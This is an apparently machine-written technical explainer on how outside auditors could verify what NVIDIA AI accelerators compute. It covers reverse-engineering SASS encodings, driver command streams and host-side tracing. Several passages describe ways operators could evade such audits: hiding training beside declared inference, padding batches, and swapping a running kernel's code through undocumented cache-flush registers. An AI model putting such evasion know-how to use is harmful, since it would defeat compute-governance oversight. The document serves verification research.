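# Verifying what an AI accelerator computes through reverse-engineered hardware interfaces

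## What an outside auditor can and cannot see of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations that make up most of the work of training and running neural networks. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another family. The operator, the party that runs the chips, may tell others, for example, that a model took a certain amount of computation to train or that a cluster is used only to answer users' requests. An auditor is an outside party who wants to check such a claim and who neither built nor runs the chips.

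Interest in such audits comes largely from AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about how AI systems were developed and how they behave. It lists classifying workloads and verifying them among the problems still open. A workload is the whole job a chip runs, such as training a model. Audits are difficult partly because the chips sit in the operator's building and partly because documentation is incomplete. NVIDIA explains at length how to program its chips but very little about the machine code they execute, and the software between a program and that machine code is partly closed. An auditor who wants to know what happened on the chip has to reconstruct some of this interface.

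### From a line of PyTorch to the tensor cores

Suppose a researcher multiplies two matrices by writing `y = x @ w` in PyTorch, the open-source Python library in which researchers write most AI models. Both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. Each entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 4,096³, or roughly 137 billion, floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone can read the source code up to this point.

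PyTorch then selects a kernel, a program that the host computer launches on the accelerator. For an ordinary matrix product, the kernel usually comes from cuBLAS, a linear algebra library that NVIDIA ships compiled, without the source code. Researchers also write their own kernels, which compilers commonly turn into PTX, an intermediate language. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes PTX as a virtual instruction set that abstracts over the hardware's physical instruction set. NVIDIA documents PTX publicly and in detail, but no chip executes it.

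NVIDIA chips execute SASS, machine code that differs between hardware generations. It is stored in a CUBIN, a file in the ELF format that Linux uses for ordinary programs. NVIDIA's manual *CUDA Binary Utilities* covers cuobjdump and nvdisasm, two tools that turn a CUBIN back into readable instructions. In one of its examples, a program adds two integers. The addition is `add.s32 %r3, %r2, %r1` in PTX and `IADD3 R9, R2, R5, RZ` in SASS for the Volta generation. The SASS version is a three-way addition whose last operand is a register that always holds zero. Next to it, the tool prints the instruction as the chip receives it, in the form of two 64-bit numbers. The manual doesn't explain what those 128 bits mean, so researchers have had to work out the encodings by experiment.

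The manual's instruction tables give a name and a few words of description for each operation in every generation from Maxwell to Blackwell. HMMA, the 16-bit matrix instruction that first appears in the table for Volta, is described as "Matrix Multiply and Accumulate". Hopper adds HGMMA, in which larger groups of threads cooperate, and QGMMA for 8-bit numbers. Blackwell adds OMMA for 4-bit numbers. None of these entries gives the size of the matrices that one instruction multiplies, so an auditor who knew how many HMMA instructions a kernel had executed could not calculate the FLOP from the table.

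A program can carry CUBINs, PTX or both. According to NVIDIA, the compiler that translates PTX at runtime is part of the GPU driver. If a program ships with only PTX, an auditor has no CUBIN to inspect in advance, because the driver generates the machine code on the operator's computer. That code depends on the driver version and the installed chip.

The driver has two parts. The user-mode driver runs inside the application's process, and the kernel-mode driver runs inside the operating system ("kernel" here means the core of the operating system). *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces how commands get from the driver to the chip. When PyTorch launches the matrix kernel, the user-mode driver translates the request into hardware commands and writes them into a memory region called the pushbuffer. It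 then places a 64-bit entry, holding the address and length of those commands, in a ring-shaped queue called the GPFIFO and advances the queue's write pointer. Finally, it "rings the doorbell" by writing the number of its channel (the context to which the queue belongs) into a register on the GPU. An engine on the GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to the unit that computes or the unit that copies data.

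None of these steps enters the operating system. The kernel-mode driver sets up the memory mappings beforehand, and the application's process then writes directly to the GPU's register. An administrator who logged system calls would see the setup but none of the launches that followed.

The user-mode driver, which does most of the translation, is closed. NVIDIA began publishing the source of its kernel-mode driver in 2022, and says that Blackwell and later chips work only with this open version. That exposes only part of the stack, because the user-mode components are the same whether the kernel-mode driver is open or closed, and firmware does much of the management work. In notes reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, NVIDIA describes its resource manager as split between the host's processor and the GPU System Processor (GSP),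 a small control processor inside the GPU. A developer quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* counted almost 900 functions in the 34 MB of firmware that accompanied the first open release.

That firmware is closed and signed. On the Ampere generation, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, code fixed in the chip's read-only memory verifies a loader, which then authenticates the GSP firmware. Hopper and Blackwell have a dedicated security processor that starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, before the driver loads. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how this processor checks a hash and an RSA signature on a first piece of firmware, which then authenticates and launches the rest. An auditor with administrator rights can rebuild the kernel-mode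 driver with measuring code inside it, as Yan and colleagues did, but a modified firmware image would fail the signature check. The signature is evidence of who issued the firmware, but it doesn't show what the firmware does.

The commands reach the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the GPU's many identical processing blocks. Each launch specifies a number of threads, arranged in thread blocks. The hardware assigns the blocks to SMs and divides each block into warps of 32 threads, which it schedules as units (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, *SAGE*, 2023). A matrix kernel typically gives each block one tile of the result, so with tiles of 128 by 128 the example needs 1,024 blocks. The warps load pieces of the two matrices into the SM's fast memory and issue HMMA or a related instruction, which makes the SM's tensor cores multiply the small matrices. NVIDIA describes this hardware only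 in outline. Ivanov and colleagues needed more detail, and they list the lack of vendor documentation and of any toolchain for writing native machine code among the obstacles they had to overcome.

An auditor has reason to study the interface beneath NVIDIA's disassemblers and profilers, because those tools show only what NVIDIA chose to expose. Nsight Systems, its timeline profiler, reports timings at the level of library calls, and Yan and colleagues point out that each timing combines several stages of the path from software to hardware. They could separate the speed of the copying hardware from the driver's overhead only after they could read the commands and issue their own. The hidden details also limit security guarantees. Because users cannot see how the hardware and driver work in detail, Ivanov and colleagues had to assume that an attacker cannot exploit undocumented capabilities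 of the GPU, and their whole scheme depends on that assumption. Any auditor who relies on the documented interface alone makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

### Four questions about a workload

An auditor may want to know which program ran, how many operations it performed, whether it was doing training or inference (using a trained model to answer requests), and which chip did the work. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

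The number of operations a program performs can depend on the size of its inputs, so an auditor who knows only the program may not be able to calculate the total. A kernel that performs 137 billion FLOP on matrices of 4,096 rows performs eight times as many on matrices of 8,192 rows, and the host can pass these sizes as parameters when it launches the kernel. The total matters because AI rules often base reporting requirements on the amount of compute used in training.

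An auditor cannot tell from the total what the work was for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) distinguishes training, which takes a model's weights and a dataset and modifies the weights, from deployment, which uses the weights to process a user's data and produce an output. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and our example could belong to either. Only training includes an optimiser step, the calculation that changes the weights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore labels a five-second stretch of a recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step. One kernel is rarely enough to tell the two apart, so an auditor needs the sequence of kernels or some outward trace of it.

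Rounding errors are the most promising clue to which chip did the work. Computers round after floating-point additions, so the order of the additions affects the last bits of the result, and that order varies with the software and the chip. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the accumulated rounding errors can serve as a signature of the setup that produced an output. Cankaya also reproduced the inference of several NVIDIA GPU variants bit for bit with a software-only emulator. An auditor therefore doesn't need to own identical hardware, but a match is weaker evidence that the chip itself was used, because an operator could in principle emulate its arithmetic too, though presumably much more slowly.

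An auditor could check the operator's own records, such as training logs and job schedules, but the operator writes these on machines it controls and could forge them. It may not need to forge them to hide training. In one of Kimpson's tests, training ran as a second process beside the declared inference, using capacity the inference left spare, while the driver switched between the two. The inference server's log could then be accurate in every line and contain no trace of the training. Cankaya describes a subtler version, in which the operator adds unreported elements to a batch of requests that the chip processes together.

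*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes replacing such logs with verifiable "receipts", issued by a dedicated processor, that record what data a chip processed and how. An operator might still smuggle in extra computation through inputs presented as training data, and this problem remains open. Logs are still useful because a detailed declaration gives the auditor specific claims to test, and several methods require one.

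### Four positions an auditor may hold

An auditor can see the most with administrator access to the host computer, which allows them to read CUBINs, replace the kernel-mode driver and capture commands as the application submits them. But the operator usually has the same rights. Ivanov and colleagues assume an adversary with full control of the host's software, who can change which kernel the GPU executes and with what parameters, and can dispatch their own kernels. An operator with that control can falsify whatever an auditor's tool reads. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose challenging the chip directly to return a checksum within a time limit. This requires a trusted verifier on the same machine and exact knowledge of the GPU model and its clock speed.

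A cloud provider owns the machines, and a customer runs the workload. The provider controls the power supply, the network and usually the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. It may not control the driver, because a customer who rents a whole GPU normally runs the driver inside their own virtual machine. A provider that shares one GPU among several customers has more access. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier system that intercepts GPU command buffers in the operating system to share a GPU in this way. Confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work to keep the host's owner out, removes most of the provider's access.

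An auditor with only physical access measures the chip from outside. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200, assuming that the operator controls all the software but cannot touch the probe. A detector fitted only to recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. The result is strong, but the trial covered only a single GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters, and it did not test an operator who tuned the evasion to the detector. The method also requires some cooperation, since the auditor must first record the permitted work on the operator's hardware. The auditor can use the current to distinguish training from declared work, but not to identify the program or count its operations.

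Some auditors have only the published model. They can run it and compare outputs, although Cankaya's exact match depends on having the right information about the original run and on software that avoids atomic functions, in which many threads update the same memory in no fixed order. They can also estimate training compute from the sizes of the model and its dataset, if the developer disclosed both. They cannot see what else the operator's chips did in the meantime.

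| Position | Methods it permits | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to the host | Tracing the driver; reading and counting kernels; challenging the chip; re-running the work; vendor telemetry (the chip's readings about itself) | The operator has not tampered with the host, or a challenge to the chip would expose it |
| Cloud provider | Power and network measurement; some telemetry; tracing and counting where the provider runs the driver | The customer does not use confidential computing |
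| Physical access only | External measurement of current or power | Reference recordings of known work |
| Published model only | Re-running the model; estimating compute from its size and data | The developer discloses inputs, settings and dataset size |

Instruction set recovery is not in the table because it doesn't depend on any of these positions. An auditor can buy or rent one chip of the same type and study it in their own laboratory, starting with NVIDIA's disassembler.

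## Recovering an undocumented instruction set

NVIDIA's disassembler prints pairs of text and bits, but NVIDIA doesn't publish an assembler, which would turn the text back into machine code. Since 2011, researchers have used these pairs to work out what the bits mean and write their own assemblers. An auditor can use an assembler to check that the disassembled text left nothing out, by confirming that the assembler can regenerate every bit of the program from the text alone. An auditor also needs an assembler to test how the chip behaves, because this requires writing native instructions that NVIDIA's compiler might never produce, as Ivanov and colleagues did for their timed checksum.

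### From compiled programs to an assembler

Examples of instructions paired with their binary encodings are easy to get. NVIDIA documents a cuobjdump option, `-xelf all`, that extracts every CUBIN from a compiled program, which often contains one for each chip generation it supports. Disassembling these files gives the text and bits of each instruction, and requires neither the source code nor a GPU.

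The next step is to find out which bits encode which part of the text. *Decoding CUDA Binary* (Hayes, Hua and colleagues, 2019) automated most of this. To find the opcode, the part that names the operation, its program starts by treating every bit as part of the opcode, then drops the bits that differ between instances of the same operation. To find operands such as register numbers, it searches the instruction for the number.

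In one example, the first operand of an FFMA (fused multiply-add) instruction was register R9. The program found 1001, the binary for nine, at three places in the 64-bit instruction, starting at bits 2, 19 and 59. Fields at these positions could be up to 10, 5 and 4 bits long, respectively. In the next FFMA, the first operand was R5. Only the position at bit 2 still matched, and only up to a length of eight bits, so two samples were enough to place the register field at bits 2 to 9.

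Some parts of the assembly text need special handling. Adding two registers and adding a register to a constant are both called IADD, but their encodings differ, so Hayes and colleagues treat them as separate operations. The text of a branch instruction usually shows an absolute address, but the bits encode a distance from the current position. The order of modifiers can also matter. PSETP.AND.OR applies the two logical steps in the opposite order from PSETP.OR.AND and has a different encoding.

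Compiled programs use only part of the instruction set, and some fields rarely vary in them. To fill the gaps, Hayes and colleagues copied each known instruction with a single bit flipped, put the copies into an executable and disassembled it again. A flip that changes `.AND` to `.OR` in the disassembly shows which bit controls the logic modifier. When a flip produced a different operation, they flipped that operation's bits as well, and continued until the results converged. The disassembler sometimes crashed on unexpected input, so they did not flip most of the opcode bits.

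The disassembler may print an instruction that the chip will not execute. Checking for this is the only step that needs the hardware, because a researcher has to place the instruction in a working kernel, launch the kernel and look at the result.

The usual test of the finished assembler is a round trip, in which the researcher disassembles an existing program, reassembles the text and compares the output with the original byte for byte. Hayes and colleagues report that their assemblers reproduced every program they tried. A round trip immediately reveals a misplaced field if the test programs use that field. It can't reveal errors in instructions those programs never use, and it doesn't test what any instruction does.

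### From hand decoding to NVIDIA's own tables

According to the change history in NVIDIA's *cuobjdump* (2012), the company first released documentation for its disassembler to a limited audience in August 2010 and added a list of instructions for its Fermi generation that October. Hou, Lai and Mikushin followed in 2011 with asfermi, an assembler for Fermi, and Gray released maxas, an assembler for the Maxwell generation, in 2014. Each assembler focused mainly on one generation, and NVIDIA kept changing the encodings. For example, when later Kepler chips let a thread use 256 registers instead of 64, a register number needed eight bits instead of six, and NVIDIA changed the layout of every instruction.

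NVIDIA also moved scheduling from the hardware to the compiler. Fermi hardware determined when each instruction could start. On Kepler, every eighth word in a program holds waiting times for the next seven instructions. On Maxwell and Pascal, every fourth word holds them for the next three. From Volta onwards, each instruction is 128 bits and includes its own scheduling bits. Hayes and colleagues covered Fermi to Pascal with one method, but they had not finished decoding Volta when they published.

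A disassembler must contain a description of the instruction set, and several recent projects have extracted it. The blogger redplait (2025), in *nvidia sass disassembler*, decrypted what he calls machine descriptions from nvdisasm, NVIDIA's disassembler, and wrote his own disassembler that uses them. Each entry gives the format of an instruction's text, its opcode and the position of every field. For example, the Hopper entry for one form of WARPSYNC, an instruction that synchronises the threads of a warp, places the opcode in bits 0 to 11 and bit 91. Bits 12 to 14 hold the predicate that determines whether a thread executes the instruction.

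DocumentSASS, a public repository by the pseudonymous developer 0xD0GF00D, contains similar text, captured while nvdisasm processes a CUBIN. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (Ma and He, 2026) turns that text into a machine-readable specification, because designing a more compact encoding required an accurate account of the current one. Names in the raw text can be misleading. For example, the rounding mode of FFMA is in a slot called "stride", so a reader has to follow cross-references to learn what the bits mean.

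Ma and He checked their specification on 3.78 million instructions from Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell programs. They decoded the bits with the specification and compared the results with values parsed independently from nvdisasm's text. The two methods agreed on every mnemonic and on all 30 million field values that both could read. This is good evidence that Ma and He understood NVIDIA's tables, but weaker evidence about the chips, because both the specification and the text come from nvdisasm.

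The test programs also used only 354 of the 975 instruction forms in the specification for Blackwell. Ma and He explain that many of the unused forms belong to graphics and fixed-function units, for which the CUDA compiler emits no code. An auditor who found such an instruction in a declared training kernel would have reason to ask why it was there.

In *EoSS*, Avalos and Rogers also run the instructions. Their framework extracts specifications from data embedded in NVIDIA's tools, generates valid encodings and patches them into kernels that execute on real hardware. They report validated instruction sets for seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, with between 443 and 1,239 executable instruction classes per generation. Claims about how these classes are encoded therefore no longer depend on the disassembler alone. The highest count is similar to Ma and He's 1,167 forms for Hopper,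 though the two projects may count variants differently.

Others have reverse-engineered ptxas, the program that translates PTX into SASS. *PTXAS v13.0* analyzes the version shipped with CUDA 13.0 entirely by decompiling it, without running it. It describes roughly 4,000 functions that each encode one variant of an instruction, along with tables of instruction latencies for each chip generation. A companion page, *sass opcodes*, lists 322 instruction names that NVIDIA disguised with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places.

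An assembler is a useful source because it maps instructions directly to bits and can contain names that NVIDIA's manuals omit, but decompiled code needs interpretation. *SASS Instruction Encoding*, from the same analysis, lists instruction widths of 64, 128 and 256 bits, whereas Ma and He describe a fixed 128-bit width from Volta to Blackwell. The other widths may be internal formats that never reach a chip, but this is hard to confirm by decompilation alone.

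### Encoding as linear algebra

Extracted tables have to be interpreted by hand, and their format may change with the next release. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, returns to pairs of text and bits but replaces the search for instruction fields with algebra. His tool, F2Asm, relies on the assumption that encoding is an affine map over F2, the field with elements 0 and 1, where addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. This means that each bit of the machine word is the XOR of a constant and some fixed selection of the operands' bits. The assumption is plausible for hardware because a decoder that copies bits from fixed positions is simple to build.

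F2Asm represents the numerical operands of an instruction x as a row of bits φ(x), which is a 1 for the constant term followed by 64 bits for each operand. The machine word is y = φ(x)W, where W is an unknown matrix of zeros and ones with 128 columns.

As a toy example with 8-bit words, suppose compiled programs contain the same instruction with registers R0, R1 and R2 in turn, encoded as 0x90, 0x94 and 0x98. The register numbers fit in two bits, and each row has three entries.

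| Register | Row: constant, high bit, low bit | Word |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 0 0 | 0x90 = 1001 0000 |
| R1 | 1 0 1 | 0x94 = 1001 0100 |
| R2 | 1 1 0 | 0x98 = 1001 1000 |
| R3 | 1 1 1 | predicted: 0x9C = 1001 1100 |

The XOR of the rows for R0, R1 and R2 is 1 1 1, which is the row for R3. If the encoding is affine, the word for R3 is therefore the XOR of the words for R0, R1 and R2, which is 0x90 ⊕ 0x94 ⊕ 0x98 = 0x9C. This word can be derived even if no compiled program in the sample used R3.

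The prediction would be wrong if even one compiled instruction that used R3 had a different word. It would fail, for example, if a chip stored the register number plus one. The fields for R0, R1 and R2 would then hold 1, 2 and 3, whose XOR is 0, but the field for R3 would hold 4.

The encoding of R4 cannot be determined from the three samples, because its number sets a bit that was zero in all of them. Continuing in steps of four would give 0xA0. Flipping the next bit of the word, as the pattern of the first two bits suggests, would give 0x80, because that bit is already 1 in 0x90. F2Asm would report the instruction as unsupported and produce no code, whereas an assembler with hand-written rules might have produced a wrong word without warning.

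F2Asm applies the same reasoning at scale through Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. It XORs each training instruction in turn with rows it has already stored, to cancel as many operand bits as possible. If some operand bits remain, the instruction contains new information, and F2Asm stores what is left as a new row. If the operand bits and the machine word both cancel to zero, the stored rows already predicted the instruction correctly. If the operand bits cancel but the word does not, the same input would need two different encodings, and F2Asm reports a contradiction.

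To encode a new instruction, F2Asm cancels its operand bits in the same way and XORs together the words of the rows it used. Gai's example is an HMMA, a tensor-core instruction, from NVIDIA's neural network library cuDNN. It multiplies the matrices in R68 and R72, adds R4 and writes the result back to R4. The instruction has five numerical values, four register operands and a predicate, so its row has 1 + 5 × 64 = 321 bits. Sixteen training instructions had determined the map for this kind of HMMA as far as the data allowed, and five of the sixteen stored rows were enough to encode the example. The third, fourth and fifth bytes of the machine code are 0x04, 0x44 and 0x48, the register numbers 4, 68 and 72.

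A single map can't cover the whole instruction set, so F2Asm learns one for each combination of mnemonic, operand types and modifiers. Within each combination, it first separates cases by properties of the operands, such as negative values or repeated registers, then merges them where one map fits. Few groups needed more than one map. Across the three generations in Gai's main test, 9,430 groups needed 9,505 maps. If many groups had stayed split, the affine fit would have shown little, since almost any encoding looks affine when the groups are small enough.

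That test used 3,225 CUBINs from NVIDIA's libraries and from open-source AI packages such as vLLM and FlashAttention. F2Asm disassembled each file, re-encoded every instruction and rebuilt the file. The executable sections, 3.41 billion bytes in total, all matched the originals.

| Generation | CUBINs | Executable sections rebuilt exactly | Instruction forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,551 | 87,141 | 389 |
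| Blackwell | 1,157 | 30,491 | 326 |
| Rubin | 517 | 32,676 | 279 |

F2Asm had learned from the same files used in this test, so a lookup table of every instruction in them would have passed too. The small amount of data F2Asm has to store is better evidence for the affine assumption. In a larger experiment on Rubin, Gai trained one encoder on 4.4 million distinct instructions and kept 54,957 rows. More than 98% of the distinct instructions could be derived from the rest by XOR, and none contradicted the stored rows.

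Gai also set aside 3,608 Rubin files, and F2Asm rebuilt them all. He had chosen files whose instructions were all covered by the training data, so they test whether F2Asm encodes instructions correctly but not how much of the instruction set it covers. To measure coverage, he used two collections that he had chosen before looking inside them, one from NVIDIA's cuTile and one from GROMACS, a molecular dynamics program. F2Asm could encode 81.5% of the instructions from cuTile and 85.4% of those from GROMACS, and it rejected the rest. It supported every instruction in only four of the 28 files in these collections, and it rebuilt those four exactly.

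After Gai fed in examples from the other 24 files, F2Asm needed only 1,504 additional rows to encode all 17,159 distinct instructions it had rejected. Fewer rows would not have been enough, because each one can extend the map in only one independent direction. Another 3,927 examples added nothing to the map because F2Asm could already predict them, and every prediction was correct.

An auditor may not need a separate study for each chip model. Gai trained one encoder on 18,015 CUBINs for five Blackwell targets, including Blackwell Ultra, and found no instruction that needed a rule specific to one target. But a new generation requires new data, because three operations that make up 8% of the instructions in his main Rubin collection appear in neither his Hopper nor his Blackwell encoder. He collected the Rubin data from a developer preview of CUDA, so an auditor could learn a new chip's encoding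 without having the chip.

### Bits that the disassembler leaves out

All these methods rely to some extent on nvdisasm, whose output is incomplete. In a Rubin version of cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for sparse matrices, Gai found that nvdisasm prints `WARPSYNC.COLLECTIVE R88, 0x9fa0` whether or not bit 18, which encodes the .PHASE1 modifier, is set. Two different machine words therefore have the same text, and an assembler cannot determine from that text which one to produce. F2Asm avoids this problem by reading the bit from the original file and adding the modifier to the text before it starts learning.

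Gai describes a similar case in DEPBAR, an instruction that waits for earlier instructions to finish. For one form of DEPBAR, nvdisasm omits bits 122 and 124 from its output. Gai found 6 ambiguous places in the files for one Blackwell target and 187 for another, and he doesn't know whether the bits have any effect. F2Asm copies them unchanged from the original. The Hopper descriptions that redplait extracted combine bits 122 to 124 with five scheduling bits into a single field for WARPSYNC and for LDC, which loads a constant. The missing bits of DEPBAR may therefore also concern scheduling, but nobody has shown this on a chip.

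The text also omits other distinctions present in the bits. On Blackwell, F2Asm initially reported 5,830 contradictions among 25 million instructions. They disappeared after Gai corrected the text for special floating-point values, the zero register and the addresses in WARPSYNC. Such corrections could hide a real failure of the affine assumption, because a researcher can always blame the text for a contradiction. That seems unlikely here, since three general rules removed every contradiction.

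nvdisasm's output can be ambiguous even where the tool works as NVIDIA intended. PNF Software, which sells a competing disassembler, explains in *Reversing Nvidia GPU’s SASS code* that the standard text of some memory instructions omits a descriptor they use to access memory. redplait found instruction words that match two descriptions, such as those of SHR and SHF, which both shift bits. nvdisasm then seems to print the description that fixes more bits.

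Two kernels with identical listings may therefore be different programs. A missing synchronisation modifier will hardly affect a count of arithmetic operations, but it matters if an auditor wants to show that the kernel on the chip is the declared one. In that case it is safer to compare the bits themselves. F2Asm's perfect round trips don't remove the problem, because they depend on details that F2Asm took from the original files.

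CUBINs for Blackwell also contain more than one version of the code. Gai found that each of the 30,491 executable sections in his Blackwell files had a counterpart in a set of sections called capmerc. *PTXAS v13.0* describes the capmerc sections as a second representation of the kernel, which supports debugging and binary patching. F2Asm preserves these sections without interpreting them. An auditor who reads only the ordinary sections would need to know whether the driver ever builds machine code from the capmerc sections.

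### What an instruction does and how long it takes

An auditor who has recovered an instruction's encoding can read and write the instruction without knowing exactly what it does. The HMMA instruction from cuDNN has the modifier 16816, which looks like the dimensions 16, 8 and 16 of a small matrix product. To confirm this, a researcher has to execute the instruction on chosen matrices and see which inputs affect which outputs. PTX documentation often helps with the first guess, because some SASS instructions have nearly exact PTX counterparts. *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, from the open-source graphics driver collection Mesa, gives `redux` as an example.

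Mesa tests encoding and behaviour separately. One set of tests compares the machine code from Mesa's compiler with nvdisasm's disassembly of it. Passing these tests shows only that the compiler wrote the intended instruction. Another set runs instructions on a GPU and checks the results against software versions of the same operations. These tests can catch a misunderstanding of what an instruction does, but they can't be exhaustive, because an instruction with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of values. Odd behaviour on rare inputs could therefore survive any practical test. The rounding inside the tensor cores needed separate experiments.

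*The ROCetta Project* (Valpey, Carleton and colleagues, 2024) takes a more rigorous approach and aims to formally specify both PTX and SASS. Such a specification would define the effect of every instruction precisely enough for automated reasoning about whole programs. It would still need tests on hardware, because a formal description of an undocumented chip can be wrong.

Timing also has to come from experiments. A microbenchmark is a very short program that isolates one property of a chip. For *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, Huerta, Cruz and their colleagues (2025) wrote short sequences of SASS by hand and placed an instruction that reads the GPU's clock before and after each one. They assembled the sequences with CuAssembler, an unofficial assembler, because a compiler might have rearranged the instructions or chosen different registers.

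Huerta and Cruz revealed conflicts between reads in the register file by timing two consecutive FFMA instructions and varying two of the registers that the second one reads. The sequence took five cycles when both registers were odd-numbered, such as R19 and R21, six when one was odd and one even, and seven when both were even, such as R18 and R20. The arithmetic was the same each time. The other registers the instructions read were all even, so the delays fit a design in which even and odd registers lie in separate banks of memory and too many reads from one bank have to queue.

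Huerta and Cruz also investigated the scheduling bits. An addition takes four cycles on the Ampere chips they studied. If the next instruction uses the sum, the compiler sets the addition's stall counter, a field that makes the warp wait, to four. When they set the counter incorrectly, the program produced wrong results, because the hardware doesn't check whether the sum is ready. The scheduling bits therefore affect what a program computes, even though they look like hints about speed. An auditor has to set them correctly when writing test kernels and consider them when comparing two kernels. F2Asm offers limited help with setting them, because it only encodes the values that the user supplies.

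Instructions such as loads from memory take a varying amount of time, so each warp tracks them with six counters instead of a fixed waiting time. A load raises a counter when it starts and lowers it when the data arrive, and a later instruction can specify which counters must be zero before it begins. Huerta and Cruz clarified these rules partly by experiment, because the unofficial documents they started from were often ambiguous or incomplete.

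They then built their findings into a simulator and compared it with a real Ampere GPU, the RTX A6000. Its predictions of running time were off by 13.98% on average, a clear improvement on the simulator researchers had used before. That is accurate enough for studying how a chip works, but too coarse for an auditor trying to detect a few per cent of hidden extra work by comparing predicted and actual running times. Such an auditor would do better to time the declared program on a reference chip.

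NVIDIA has exact figures for at least some instruction latencies. Mesa's list of resources mentions NVIDIA documents on them that Red Hat holds under a non-disclosure agreement, and names two people developers can ask for missing values.

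## Tracing a closed driver and its firmware

An auditor who can read machine code still doesn't know which programs an operator ran. With administrator access to the host computer, the auditor can look for them in the traffic between the host and the chip.

### How work reaches the chip

The host controls a GPU through registers, which are storage locations inside the chip that hold settings and status. These registers are mapped to a range of memory addresses called BAR0, so the driver can set a register with an ordinary memory write. The doorbell is one such register. A second address range gives the host access to the GPU's own memory.

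Most work travels through the pushbuffer and the GPFIFO queue, but the commands there don't contain the kernels themselves. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, NVIDIA's user-mode driver copies a kernel's machine code into GPU memory during set-up. For each launch, it then prepares a descriptor called the Queue Metadata (QMD). The QMD contains the number and size of the thread blocks, the registers and memory the kernel needs, and the addresses of its code and arguments. The arguments can include the dimensions of the data. For the matrix product in the first section, an auditor who captured the QMD and the arguments would see 1,024 thread blocks and probably the matrix dimension, 4,096. Together with the kernel's code, that should be enough to calculate the 137 billion FLOP.

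The kernel-mode driver also sends requests to the firmware on the GSP, the control processor inside the GPU. It writes each request into a queue in host memory, and the GSP writes its reply into a second queue. These requests concern initialisation and resource management rather than individual launches.

All this traffic passes through the host, so an auditor with administrator rights can in principle record it, though no single tool covers everything.

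### Watching the registers

Nouveau is an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Its developers had to work out what the registers do by observing NVIDIA's own driver. Nouveau's *Tools* lists several programs they wrote for this. An early one, REnouveau, ran small graphics tests and checked which registers changed. The developers call this clean-room reverse engineering because they did not disassemble NVIDIA's binaries.

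Another tool, mmiotrace, is now part of the Linux kernel. *In-kernel memory-mapped I/O tracing*, in the kernel documentation, explains how it works. When a driver maps a range of registers, mmiotrace marks the memory pages in that range absent. The driver's next access therefore causes a page fault, which hands control to mmiotrace. It marks the page present, lets the processor execute the one instruction that faulted, and marks the page absent again. It then decodes the instruction and logs the time, the address, the value and whether the access was a read or a write.

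The log is raw data that someone still has to interpret, as Karol Herbst pointed out in a nouveau mailing list thread started by Lecocq (2021), *How to reverse engineer a PCI-Express driver under Linux ?*. The program demmio helps by looking up each address in rnndb, Nouveau's database of register descriptions. Much of what outsiders know about these registers comes from such work. In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) found that documentation was scarce and usually came from developers who had partly reverse-engineered the official driver.

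mmiotrace's main limitation for an audit is that it can't trace accesses made from user space. CUDA programs ring the doorbell from user space, so their launches never appear in the log. mmiotrace also takes all but one of the host's CPUs offline, because another CPU could access a page while it is briefly present, and the log would be missing that event with no sign of the gap. An operator is unlikely to accept that on a production server. The auditor also has to start mmiotrace before the driver loads, because it records only accesses to ranges that the driver maps while tracing is active.

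Register accesses can still matter after a kernel has started. Zhu and colleagues found unpublished registers that flush the GPU's instruction caches, and used them to replace the code of a running kernel on NVIDIA GPUs that are now several generations old. If this still works on newer GPUs, even a perfect record of launches would list the original kernel but not its replacement.

### System calls and substitute libraries

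A log of system calls records set-up but not launches. According to Gu and colleagues, the user-mode driver calls the kernel-mode driver mainly to initialise CUDA, create channels, fetch encryption keys and clean up memory. The log can therefore show which processes prepared to use the GPU and when.

These calls are more useful when combined with other records. Yan and colleagues noted the addresses that the operating system returned when the driver mapped memory, then searched for them in commands they had captured. The matches showed which regions held the pushbuffer and the GPFIFO.

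In an earlier paper, *Enabling OS Research by Inferring Interactions in the Black-Box GPU Stack*, Menychtas, Shen and Scott (2013) worked out enough of the interface for the operating system to intercept the start and completion of arbitrary GPU requests. They wanted to control scheduling, but an auditor could use the same information to measure how long each request took. They described their tools as "insufficiently robust for production use".

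Another approach is to substitute a library that the closed driver uses. Linux can load the substitute ahead of the original, so that it records each call and passes it on. Gu and colleagues did this with OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that NVIDIA's user-mode driver calls when the GPU runs in confidential computing mode. They could see each cryptographic operation and which key the driver used. An auditor could wrap CUDA's launch functions in the same way to record the block counts and arguments of each launch.

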